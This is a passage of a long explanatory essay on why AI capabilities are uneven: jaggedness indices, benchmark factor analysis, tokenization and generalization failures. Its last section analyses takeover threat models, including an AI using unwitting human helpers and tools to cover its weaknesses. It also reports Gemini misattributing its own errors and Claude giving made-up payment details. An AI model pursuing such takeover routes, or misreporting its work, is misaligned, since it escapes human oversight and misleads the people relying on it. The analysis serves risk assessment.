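| With multiplication at −2 (immediate answer) | −0.34 | 1.70 | −2.00 |
| With multiplication at 3 (extended reasoning) | 1.32 | 1.71 | −1.02 |

The model goes from far below people to far above them at multiplication, but J hardly changes. J measures only how far the scores lie from the model's own mean, so a score far below the mean raises it as much as one equally far above. The mean shows that the model improved, but not where. People who ask about a weakness usually want something closer to the lowest z-score, which is one simple measure of the capability floor, the level a system reaches even on its weakest relevant tasks.

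#### The choice of tasks

J also changes if a tester adds tasks of a kind already in the profile. If we gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten mathematics tests instead of one, each with a z-score of 1.99, J would fall from 1.50 to about 0.87. The model would look much smoother, although it had not changed. To compare models by this index, we therefore need a principled list of tasks.

Morris and colleagues suggest three sources for such a list. Theories of human cognition offer ten to twenty broad abilities, a manageable number, but may miss abilities that people don't have. Lists of practical skills are easier for users to interpret but can be very long; one European list has about 14,000 skills. A list based on what people use AI for would suit policymakers but would keep changing as AI changed the economy.

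The two tests in the example have ceilings. A perfect score gives a z-score of 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 on the visual puzzles, so a model that made no mistakes would have a J of 0.47 instead of 0. Gemini 3 Pro already had 14.25 of the 15 points in mathematics, so nearly all further progress would have to come from the visual puzzles. These ceilings may explain some of the apparent smoothing.

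#### The people in the comparison

The example also compares the models with two different groups of people. Morris and colleagues treat people who take the mathematics competition as experts, while the average for the visual puzzles comes from a more general group. Most adults would score close to zero in the competition, so both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics if compared with them. J would then be about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro.

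Very easy tasks cause a different problem, because a low z-score on them can mean either that the model fails completely or that it makes a few more mistakes than people do. Suppose people average 99% on some simple sums, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A model that gets 95% right is four standard deviations below the human average, which is clipped to −3, the same score it would get if every answer were wrong. On a harder test with a human average of 60% and a standard deviation of 20 points, the same 95% would give a z-score of 1.75.

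#### Models with and without tools

The proposed index compares an unaided model with unaided people, although in practice both would often have a calculator or a search engine. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and suggest also measuring whole systems, including their tools. This could change the result for arithmetic, because a model with a calculator would be far better at long multiplication than unaided people but probably no better than people with calculators.

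They also distinguish the jaggedness that developers measure from the jaggedness that users notice. A user who doesn't know how to phrase a request, or who never turns on the reasoning mode, may see weaknesses that don't appear in the developer's tests. The two can also differ if the tests leave out tasks that users care about.

### One factor behind many scores

Models that score well on one benchmark (a standard set of test questions) tend to score well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks on different subjects as between those on the same subject, so a model that is good at programming tests is probably also good at mathematics tests.

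Researchers study this pattern with principal component analysis. They start with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then find the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between models, called the first component. If it captures most of the variation, a single number per model predicts most of that model's scores fairly well.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the benchmark scores of 77 open models from 21 families. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three explained about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, while the other two mainly reflected reasoning and programming.

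The first component captures a smaller share of the variation in newer benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that it captured about half. The second component was much weaker and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the highest scorers were all versions of Claude.

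The share of variance explained by a general factor depends heavily on which models are in the sample. A sample that runs from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025 will produce a strong general factor, because GPT-2 is worse than Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly everything. The same would happen in a study that tested both small children and adults.

The share of variation explained by the first component is hard to compare between models and people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports a share of 90% for 19 language models on five benchmarks, while the share for people is typically 40% to 60%. The higher share doesn't show that the models' abilities are more general than people's, because the models came from a period of rapid improvement and differed greatly in overall quality.

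Krakauer also suggests that the general factor weakened when reasoning models arrived. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. A drop would make sense if extended reasoning helps much more with some tasks than with others. But the later group had only four models, far too few to establish a drop. Four models can yield at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

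#### How models can be uneven and still share one factor

Suppose three models have these scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% |
| B | 70% | 20% |
| C | 80% | 30% |

Each of these three models scores 50 points higher on mathematics than on the puzzles, so its puzzle score can be calculated from its mathematics score, and one factor explains all of the variation between the models. But if people scored 60% on both, all three models would still be very uneven compared with people.

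Principal component analysis can't detect this kind of unevenness because it starts by subtracting each benchmark's average across all the models, which removes any weakness that every model has to the same degree. Unlike Morris and colleagues' index, which compares one model with people, the analysis shows how models differ from one another.

Real models seem to be uneven in similar ways. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight groups of abilities for a range of AI systems and found that their profiles had broadly the same shape but differed in overall level. General knowledge, language and social understanding were among the strongest abilities in most systems. Planning and object permanence (the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight) were among the weakest.

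The general factor also gives little information about reasoning settings, because Epoch AI kept only the best score on each benchmark when it had results for the same model at several settings. Such an analysis would omit GPT-5's very low score on the word-sorting puzzles at minimal effort. Keeping only the best score makes sense for tracking the best that models can do, but it removes the difference between settings, which matters most for arithmetic.

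The factor also doesn't show that models have a single underlying ability. Epoch AI points out that the scores would look much the same if developers worked separately on many unrelated skills and improved them all at once. It sees the Claude pattern as slight evidence for this explanation, since Anthropic has concentrated on programming and its models have not been exceptional at advanced mathematics.

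### A profile by cognitive ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its capability profile, based on a leading theory of human cognitive abilities, covers ten broad abilities worth 10 points each, so a system that matched such an adult in all ten would score 100%.

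| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models got full marks for arithmetic, which was worth two of the ten mathematics points. GPT-5's errors in long multiplication came from a very different test. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether a model could calculate as well as an educated adult, and their sample question is a school word problem about buying pens. Kreitner and colleagues used much longer numbers. GPT-5 also ran in automatic mode in the Hendrycks test, so it could reason when the router selected that option.

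One sample speed question is which number is larger, 5.11 or 5.9. Neither model scored any points on this kind of quick comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the low speed scores to slow or missing abilities with images and sound, so the result doesn't show that the models chose the wrong number.

The most striking gap is in long-term memory, where both models scored zero because they could not keep what they learned from one conversation to the next. Developers can work around this by giving a model very long texts to read each time, just as they can compensate for unreliable recall with a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is. That is a good reason to exclude them when measuring how closely a model resembles a human mind, but an assessment of what a system can accomplish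 should include any that work.

The profile describes models from 2023 and 2025, but newer systems also have weaknesses relative to people. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review from July 2026, lists reliability over long tasks, genuine novelty and efficient learning among the advantages people still have.

#### Adding up the profile

Hendrycks and colleagues caution that their total can mislead, since a system could score 90% and still have no long-term memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a total that penalises imbalance. It uses several kinds of average. For scores of 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 50, the geometric mean (the square root of 90 × 10) is 30, and the harmonic mean, which is stricter still, is 18. For scores of 50 and 50, all three are 50. Fourati takes a continuous range of averages from the ordinary to the harmonic and calculates their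 overall mean. This reduces GPT-5's total from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. (Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total in the table.)

The geometric mean depends a lot on how zeros are treated. The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes the whole mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 1% instead would give about 39%. No test of long-term memory is precise enough to distinguish a score of 1% from that tiny number.

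Whether models appear to be becoming more balanced can also depend on the summary measure. GPT-5 scores more than three times as high as GPT-4 on Fourati's measure, which rises with both the level of the ten scores and their balance. But the standard deviation, which measures only their spread, rose from about 27 points for GPT-4 to 31 for GPT-5 on a scale from 0 to 100, because GPT-5 improved greatly in several areas and not at all in others. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the full profile alongside any total.

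## Why language models are strong and weak in unexpected places

Language models have uneven abilities for several reasons. They read text as tokens, which obscure individual letters and digits. Their training covers some skills far more thoroughly than others, and they often fail to apply a skill to a slightly different problem. They also can't permanently learn from the work they do. Some of the apparent strangeness comes from comparing them with people. Several well-known gaps have closed since 2024, sometimes because models improved in general and sometimes, it seems, because developers trained them on the specific questions they had failed.

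### Arithmetic among other weak spots

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys research on what models get wrong and sorts the failures into three types. Fundamental failures come from how models are built and trained, and affect many tasks. Limitations affect a particular area, such as social reasoning. Robustness problems appear when a small change to a question changes the result.

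Language models' fundamental failures include errors in counting and basic arithmetic. They also include the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" often can't infer "B is A". Models may also know two facts but fail to combine them, and they lose track of updates because of earlier information in the same text far more than people do. In social reasoning, newer models pass many standard tests of what another person believes, but small changes to the story can still cause errors. Models also make mistakes about the size, weight and position of ordinary objects, which Song and colleagues attribute to learning from text without physical experience.

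Poor arithmetic differs from most of these weaknesses because a calculator can largely make up for it. According to the survey, reliance on such tools increasingly draws attention away from research on how well models calculate by themselves.

"Fundamental" may be too strong a word for some of these failures. The survey traces counting errors largely to the architecture of today's models, but Bai and colleagues got a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers just by changing its training. Much of the research also concerns older models such as GPT-4 and o1, so the survey is a better guide to the kinds of mistakes models make than to what the newest models still get wrong.

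### Letters hidden inside tokens

The best-known example of a simple task that language models fail is counting the r's in "strawberry". Most models' tokens are based on how often pieces of text occur, so a common word takes only a few tokens. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a model never receives "strawberry" as ten letters. It might receive "str", "aw" and "berry", and it can count the r's only if it has learned which letters each token contains.

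*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on eight open models. Five of its tasks, such as counting the characters in a string or checking whether it contains a given letter, used both English words and random strings of the same lengths. Random strings break into shorter tokens, about 1.9 characters each compared with 3.2 for English, so each token hides fewer characters. Random strings should therefore be easier if hidden characters are the main problem, and harder if unfamiliarity is. Results for English and random text differed clearly in 25 of 197 comparisons, and the random text was easier in 23 of them.

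Larni and colleagues also report that without extended reasoning, models counted the characters correctly in 97.7% of one-token English words but only 46.2% of words with six or more tokens. With reasoning, the figures were 100% and 75%. This is weaker evidence, because words with more tokens are usually longer, and the characters in longer words are harder to count anyway.

Tokens don't fully explain these errors, since most of the 197 comparisons showed no clear difference. *CharBench* (2025) found that success at counting a letter depended more on how many times the letter occurred than on how the word was split. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to be keeping count, which a model still has to do even when it spells a word out so that each letter is visible.

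The way tokenization splits numbers causes similar trouble in long sums. But tokenization can't explain mistakes on questions that don't depend on individual letters or digits.

### What the training data covers

A model will tend to be better at things that appear often in its training data. In Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), an interview, Karpathy gives the example of chess, which improved a lot between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many people took this as a sign of general progress, but he says OpenAI had added a huge amount of chess data to the training text. (He was repeating something he had read online, not describing his own work.)

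Training data can also make a model look more capable than it is. According to Melanie Mitchell, the computer scientist who wrote the Yale Review essay on jagged intelligence, GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming questions published before 2021, when its training data ended, but much worse on later ones. The model had probably seen many of the older questions during training.

Even plenty of practice at a task may teach only the parts of a skill that the task requires. Tsiokos (2026) trained very small networks on an artificial game in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* In each round, a network saw a board with four weights placed in five slots and had to predict what kind of board would come next. The right prediction depended on the total weight in the first slot and on earlier boards, but not on the other four slots.

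After training, a simple program could read the first slot's total from the network's internal state 97–98% of the time, but only 5–10% of the time for the other slots. The networks' predictions were almost perfect on average, but on some specially constructed sequences they were off by about 25 percentage points. Giving the networks the exact totals removed many of the errors but not all. Tsiokos concludes that the networks perform unevenly partly because they encode only some of the underlying sums well, and leaves open whether the same is true of larger systems.

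A shortage of data can't fully explain poor arithmetic. When Bai and colleagues trained transformers only on four-digit multiplication using the standard method, accuracy stayed below 1%.

### Training on answers that software can check

The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models works best with answers that software can check. Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* calls these answers "verifiable". For example, software can check whether a program passes its tests, but no fixed procedure can judge a novel.

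Karpathy thinks verifiability is half of the explanation for jaggedness and what developers choose to work on is the other half, which he sums up as "verifiable" plus "labs care". In an April 2026 post quoted by Willison, he wrote that programming had improved so dramatically because software can check the results and because business customers value it, so the largest part of the team works on it.

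The theory fits the broad pattern of strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI's first reasoning models improved most in mathematics, logic and programming. In an interview with Sana Labs, Ethan Mollick said AI was still terrible at long fiction because it relied on clichés, always wrote in the same voice and couldn't plot well. But people had already noticed this pattern, so the fit is weaker evidence for the theory than an experiment that varied the training would be.

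Arithmetic is a difficult case for the first half of the theory, because the product of two numbers is very easy to check, yet models are poor at long multiplication when they have to answer immediately. The second half can explain this, since developers have little reason to spend money on a skill that a calculator already provides. But outsiders rarely know what a company has trained its models on, so it is easy to decide afterwards that the company must have cared about whatever improved.

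Karpathy is still puzzled by some failures. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he said that if someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away, leading models advise walking, even though the person needs to bring the car. He found it absurd that Claude Opus 4.7 could restructure 100,000 lines of code and still make this mistake. He did not mention the reasoning setting, which could matter a great deal for a trick question.

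### Success on one version and failure on the next

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, blames a more basic weakness. Mitchell quotes him as saying models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they are worse at applying what they have learned to new cases. The clearest evidence comes from a problem about a girl called Alice.

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a short puzzle: "Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have?" The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. The puzzle had four versions that differed only in the numbers, none of them above 7, and each model answered every version at least 30 times with each type of prompt. GPT-4 averaged 48%, but it got one version right nearly every time and another almost never. Most other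 models without extended reasoning averaged below 40%, and many never gave a right answer.

The researchers then kept the rest of the problem but asked different questions: how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. These questions test whether a model can interpret the family relations, add the numbers and identify Alice as a girl. Models that had failed the original problem did well on all of them, and most of the large swings disappeared. The models could handle each part but couldn't reliably combine them.

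Extra training on the problem did not fix this. After training on many examples, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from nearly 0% to nearly 100% on most versions of the original problem, but it still did badly on a similar problem that mentioned both Alice and her brother Bob. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did well on the original and badly on the similar problem. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original had leaked into its training data, which is possible, though Anthropic released the model only a month after the problem became public.

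Extended reasoning improved average performance but did not remove the swings in performance. The researchers tested reasoning models on less familiar versions of the problem, including one about friends instead of siblings, to reduce the risk that the questions had leaked into training data. The table compares the results with scores on AIME 2024, a much harder mathematics competition.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Friends problem |
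|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 52.9% |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-8B | 41.7% | 15.0% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 10.7% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 0.3% |

The last result is so far below the smaller Qwen model's that the cause may be something peculiar to the 32B version. Two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3-mini and o1-preview, averaged above 70% across the harder versions and varied much less, although the researchers can't rule out that these models had seen similar problems. The models in the study are from 2025 or earlier, and Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their variations are not very diverse. The study shows that a model can score high on a hard test and still have a weakness like this, but it doesn't establish that today's best models do.

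Mitchell connects poor generalisation to how models learn. She argues that people actively seek information and try things out in the world, while models learn to predict the next token. This may be right, but weak generalisation by itself is more a description of the failures than an explanation of them. It doesn't explain why GPT-4 could solve the same problem with one set of small numbers and not with another.

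### No learning on the job

A language model normally can't learn permanently from its mistakes the way a new employee can, because its weights stay fixed once training ends. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Mollick calls this a major source of jaggedness and warns that it may be harder to solve than researchers expect.

A language model's lack of memory helps explain why it can do well on exams and poorly in a job. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner describes a colleague who manages grants at Georgetown University. The colleague has to know which guidance is out of date, whom to ask for an exception and how to stay on good terms with them. The work isn't especially intellectual, but it would be very hard to put everything she knows into a prompt.

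A model could in principle keep training on its own experience, but Karpathy argued in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that "model collapse" prevents models from learning as people do. Model collapse is the loss of variety and quality in models that train on their own output.

Missing memory doesn't explain errors on the car-wash question or the Alice problem, because the prompt contains all the information the model needs.

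### The human yardstick

Any system that developed differently from people would probably look uneven beside them, doing well at some tasks they find hard and badly at some they find easy. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), Karpathy writes that human brains adapted to help a tribe survive in the jungle, while language models adapted to imitate text, collect rewards in mathematics puzzles and win users' votes.

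Tests designed for people also make models' abilities harder to judge. Mitchell points out that they rely on the test-taker not having memorised large parts of the internet. A high score on a bar exam is therefore weaker evidence that a model could do a lawyer's job than that a person could.

Coey notes in *On Jaggedness* that people are also uneven compared with one another. He worries more that AI may be uneven in an alien way that our institutions aren't built to handle. By contrast, we know roughly what mistakes to expect from a new accountant and have procedures for catching them.

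However, the choice of standard can't explain the Alice results. They compare a model with itself on a single problem, so the swings would be strange by any standard.

### Which gaps have closed

When a model is known to fail a question, a developer can fix the failure by training the model on that question or by making it better at the whole kind of task. Only the second approach should also help with similar questions.

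Letter counting shows signs of both. By November 2025, the leading models answered the strawberry question correctly when asked directly, according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026). But slight variations still caused mistakes. Gemini, for example, failed when "strawberry" had an extra r and the question included a confusing remark in brackets. The paper assumes that recent models were trained on the original question. Its examples come from a few deliberate attempts to make the models fail, so they show that mistakes were easy to find but not how common they were.

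There is also evidence of broader improvement. Larni and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 on counting characters, and accuracy rose with size from 69.8% to 88.0% to 95.8%. Half the items were random strings, which the models could hardly have memorised. But when asked to copy the text between two character positions in a long document, the two larger models each got only 0.5% right. The best of the study's eight models got 6.75% right, with reasoning on. A short program could do this task perfectly, so the weakness is in what these fairly small models can do without tools.

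The change is much larger on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. About 16 months later, in September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra. The low score in 2025 therefore did not reflect a lasting limit of language models.

We can't tell from the two scores how much of the gain came from targeted training. The puzzles are famous and software can check the answers, so they meet both of Karpathy's conditions for rapid progress. Training on many similar puzzles could have produced much of the gain, but so could a more general improvement at working out rules.

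Sensitivity to irrelevant information has lasted longer. One of Mitchell's examples is a word problem about a boy who picks kiwis over three days, which adds that five of them were smaller than average. Researchers at Apple found that models did substantially worse on problems with such remarks. In July 2026, *Wrong and More Confident* reported that irrelevant information still reduced accuracy on a graduate economics exam, most of all on problems the models rated as easy.

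Even without the distraction, those ratings were a poor guide to success, except in picking out the hardest problems. The models got about 67% right in each of the two quarters they rated easiest, 59% in the third and 38% in the hardest.

Models may also improve in general without improving as much on the hardest tasks. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) found that as models grew larger, their answers to easy questions became more consistent. Their answers to the hardest questions stayed as inconsistent as before or became more so, although this last trend was noisy.

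### Whether unevenness will last

Toner thinks AI may keep getting better while remaining bad at some important things. One reason is that some kinds of work are hard to check, and another is that the context can be hard to put into a prompt. She also points to adversaries, since a military system faces an enemy trying to make it fail, while a scientist's AI assistant usually works with people who want it to succeed. Her last reason is the physical world, because much laboratory work depends on years of building and adjusting equipment by hand.

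Some people expect these gaps to disappear once AI can do AI research, because it could then fix its remaining weaknesses. Toner accepts that they might be right. She also says that AI could remain uneven and still be very disruptive soon, and eventually surpass people at most or all things. She argues that the order in which abilities arrive, and the time between them, could matter a great deal.

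Mollick argues that even a small weakness can hold up a whole task. In one study he describes, GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 systematic reviews of medical research in two days, a task that would traditionally have taken about 12 years of work. It was more accurate than the human reviewers, but it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. A person still had to deal with these gaps, even though they caused less than 1% of the errors.

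When developers remove such a bottleneck, progress can be sudden. Mollick's example is Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro. AI could already summarise documents well, but it made dull slides because it had to build them with code. Once image quality was good enough, it could draw each slide as a picture. He therefore recommends watching bottlenecks rather than benchmarks.

The writer Tomas Pueyo, whom Mollick discusses, takes a different view. He argues that if AI improves quickly while human ability stays much the same, even AI's weakest skills could eventually exceed ours. A model might still be much worse at running a vending machine than at mathematics, but better than any person at both. Mollick doubts that this will happen for every skill, because a lasting weakness, such as a lack of memory, could prevent AI from doing some human tasks.

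Weaknesses may also matter less over time, even if they remain. Coey expects companies to reorganise jobs around what AI does reliably, because there may be a lot of money in making work less messy and easier to divide. A company could give the steps that AI does badly to a person or another program, or redesign the work to remove them.

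## Does failing at arithmetic show that a model could not take over?

Failing at arithmetic is weak evidence that an AI system could not take over. Even if a takeover involved a lot of calculation, the system could use a reasoning mode or a calculator. Mistakes on easy questions also predict less about a language model's ability to do harder things than they do about a person's. Weaknesses that no tool can easily make up for, such as poor judgement, are better evidence, as are signs that models cope badly with unfamiliar situations. The opposite argument, that a brilliant result shows AI is close to taking over, has similar flaws.

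The argument that a model that fails at arithmetic could not take over has two versions. One is that takeover requires arithmetic, so a system that can't do arithmetic can't take over. The other is that a system that fails at something so easy will also fail at the much harder things takeover requires. The second version could be right even if a takeover involved no arithmetic.

### Who has made the argument

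The clearest example is *Relax, humans! Here’s why I find ChatGPT reassuringly stupid*, a newspaper column by Jonathan Margolis about a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. Margolis asked ChatGPT how many blades of grass there are on a football pitch. It produced a screen full of sums and answered 140 billion. When he went back to it later, it answered 150 to 500 million or more. Five other chatbots gave figures between 250 million and 5 billion.

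Margolis then worked it out with a calculator. A turf supplier gives up to 200,000 blades per square metre, and a pitch covers 7,140 to 10,800 square metres, which makes about 1.4 to 2.1 billion blades. He writes that he won't be convinced until AI gives consistent answers to this question. He finds the technology very useful, and he expects an AI that tried to take over would make a mess of it, as people have.

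The multiplication in this question is easy, and the answers probably differ mostly because the density of grass is uncertain. Margolis's figure uses the supplier's maximum density, so the true number could be well below it. Only the answer of 140 billion is clearly absurd, because it would require about 1,300 blades per square centimetre even on the largest pitch. ChatGPT wrote out its working and still gave that answer. The column is therefore better evidence of a poor sense of what is plausible than of an inability to multiply, and it supports the indicator form more than the necessity form.

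The economics writer Noah Smith argued from missing abilities more generally in Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023). He pointed out that language models couldn't do physics, play Go, act without a prompt or deal with a bank's computers unless someone built them to, but accepted that a different kind of AI might one day kill us all. One reader objected that hardly anyone in AI safety feared the chatbots of the day, and that people in the field worried about their successors. Parts of Smith's list are also out of date. By 2025, as Toner describes, models in an experiment called AI Village were operating computers and competing to sell merchandise online.

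Economics from the Top Down's *No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (2023) argues that when a machine speaks fluently, we wrongly assume it has basic human abilities. It adds that few people consider calculators an existential risk, even though calculators, combined with physics, made weapons far more accurate. Skill at arithmetic is evidently not enough to make a machine a threat.

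In 2024, a research team made a version of the indicator form of the argument, based on tests instead of anecdotes. According to IFLScience's *AI Models Like ChatGPT Do Not Pose An Existential Threat To Humanity*, the team found no sign of emergent complex reasoning in language models. It concluded that we need not fear a model doing something unexpected, innovative and dangerous, though it warned of misuse for fake news and fraud. GZERO Media's *Is the existential threat of AI overblown* names Harish Tayyar Madabushi as one of the researchers. The study predates the wide use of extended reasoning, so its conclusion may not hold for later systems.

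### Getting the sum done

The necessity form of the argument is logically valid, but both of its premises are doubtful. The premises are that takeover requires reliable arithmetic and that the system can't do reliable arithmetic, and the conclusion is that the system can't take over.

The claim that a model can't do arithmetic is often true of only one setting. GPT-5's accuracy on long multiplications rose from 14% to 98% when Kreitner and colleagues raised its reasoning effort. A defender of the argument could reply that even with more reasoning, the model is too slow and error-prone to do hundreds of long calculations by itself.

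A plan may need correct figures, but the planner doesn't have to calculate them. A general who is bad at mental arithmetic can still organise a supply line, because someone on the staff has a calculator. An AI system could likewise get its figures from software, another model or a person.

Human helpers could also make up for more important gaps than arithmetic, such as a language model's inability to act in the physical world. In slides for an ethics webinar, Haeggstroem writes that an AI without robots has "an excellent alternative: humans". This is a reply to the common objection that language models aren't dangerous because they only write text, while real danger requires physical action.

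Smith considered this possibility in Noahpinion and argued that if some people would release a bioweapon for money, a human fanatic would eventually pay them to do it, with or without AI. He also thought that rogue chatbots would start by talking people into smaller acts of harm, which would put everyone on guard. This second point is a problem for any plan that relies on helpers, since every request could make someone suspicious. But helpers who think the work is ordinary have nothing to report. In the scenario Smith was criticising, the laboratory that makes the dangerous material believes it has a normal customer.

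### Weaknesses that tools don't fix

A tool is useful only if the system detects that it needs one. In AI Village, Google's Gemini wrote a blog post about its troubles with the online shop, including a publish button that didn't respond. Toner reports that all but one of these "bugs" were Gemini's own mistakes. It couldn't click accurately, but it attributed the errors to the software. A system that misdiagnoses its errors in this way is unlikely to look for help with its clicking.

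Some weaknesses are also much harder to delegate to a tool than arithmetic. In Anthropic's Project Vend, Claude ran a small shop for the company's employees. When someone offered $100 for drinks that cost $15, Claude said it would consider the offer but didn't accept it. It sometimes gave customers made-up payment details, and it sold metal objects at a loss without looking up what they cost. A calculator would not have helped, because the arithmetic was trivial and Claude's mistake was failing to check.

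Other models or people could supply some of this judgement. Toner suggests that people may keep making up for AI's weaknesses for quite a long time. But people who help with judgement need to understand the plan much better than people who do a sum, so they are more likely to see its purpose and refuse. It is therefore harder to get help with judgement in secret than help with arithmetic.

Long-term coherence, the ability to keep a plan on course over weeks or months, is even harder to supply from outside the system. A file of notes can store facts and decisions, but the system has to consult the notes and detect when they no longer fit the situation. If a person does this instead, that person largely controls the plan.

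The necessity form is therefore much more convincing for judgement or planning than for arithmetic. Morris and colleagues, for example, think a model probably needs some minimal level of memory or planning skill to have much impact, even if it is very good at mathematical reasoning. The shop and AI Village examples are from 2025, so they don't show that current models still fall below that level.

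### How one weakness affects the odds

A simple calculation shows how much a single weakness could matter. Suppose that a takeover has five requirements and fails if any one of them is missing. If a system meets each requirement with a probability of 0.9, and the requirements are independent, it meets all five with a probability of

0.9⁵ = 0.59.

Now suppose that one requirement is arithmetic, and the system meets it with a probability of only 0.1. The overall probability drops to

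0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.07.

If the system has a calculator that works 80% of the time when its own arithmetic fails, the probability of getting the sums right is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. The overall probability rises to

0.9⁴ × 0.82 = 0.54.

| Situation | Probability of meeting the arithmetic requirement | Probability of meeting all five |
|---|---|---|
| The system is good at arithmetic | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| It is bad at arithmetic and has no substitute | 0.10 | 0.07 |
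| It is bad at arithmetic but has a substitute that works 80% of the time | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| As above, but it notices that it needs the substitute only half the time | 0.46 | 0.30 |

(These probabilities are made up to illustrate the structure of the argument. They are not estimates of the risk.)

A single weakness can block the whole plan, as the necessity form assumes, but a fairly good substitute removes nearly all of the obstacle. The last row shows that a substitute helps less when the system often fails to notice that it needs one. If the system uses the calculator in only half the cases where it should, and the calculator works 80% of the time, it helps in only 40% of those cases.

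#### What the independence assumption hides

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if a system that meets one requirement is no more or less likely to meet the others. But the requirements probably share causes, so a better model is likely to do better on several of them at once, just as benchmark scores tend to rise together.

The overall probability in the first case can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, rather than exactly 0.59, depending on how the requirements are related. It is 0.9 if a system always meets either all five requirements or none, and 0.5 if no two requirements ever fail together. But if one requirement has a probability of 0.1 and no substitute, the overall probability cannot exceed 0.1 however the requirements are related, so it matters a great deal whether a substitute exists.

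A substitute can also share the weakness it is meant to make up for. A second copy of the same model might overlook the same mistake, whereas a calculator fails for different reasons than the model does. This is another reason arithmetic is easier to replace than judgement.

The example also assumes a single attempt. If each attempt had a 0.07 probability of success, ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. But copies of one model would tend to fail in the same way, and each failure could alert people, so later attempts might be less likely to succeed. The example also assumes that every route to a takeover has the same five requirements. If the requirements differ, a weakness that blocks one route may not block another.

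### What easy mistakes can predict

The indicator form depends instead on whether systems that can do the hard task are much less likely to fail the easy one than systems that can't. If both kinds of system fail the easy task about equally often, the failure is almost worthless as evidence.

Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a person could run a complicated secret operation. Suppose also that 1% of people who could do this would get 5.9 − 5.11 wrong, compared with 30% of people who could not. If the person gets it wrong, the odds that they could run the operation fall to 1 to 30, or about 3%.

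For language models that have to answer at once, the two figures might be 60% and 70%. The odds after a mistake would be 60 to 70, or about 46%, so we would have learned very little. (All these percentages are made up, but the models' figures would be close together if immediate arithmetic is a weakness that capable and incapable models share.)

According to Smith in Noahpinion, we judge how clever people are by talking to them because we know or assume that human intelligence "always comes as a complete package". He compares a language model to the old joke with a fake hand in a sleeve, where we see the hand and assume there is an arm. He argues that good conversation doesn't prove that a model has other abilities. But if its abilities don't come as a package, a failed sum doesn't prove that it lacks them either.

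Toner gives an example of how uneven a model's abilities can be. In 2024, leading models got about half of a set of PhD-level science questions right but struggled to say whether two lines crossed once or twice. She thinks her three-year-old could probably do the line task within a year but would still be nowhere near answering the science questions.

The general factor in benchmark scores can't show what a weakness shared by all models predicts about their other abilities, so it is not a good reply to this.

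### Mistakes that may reveal something deeper

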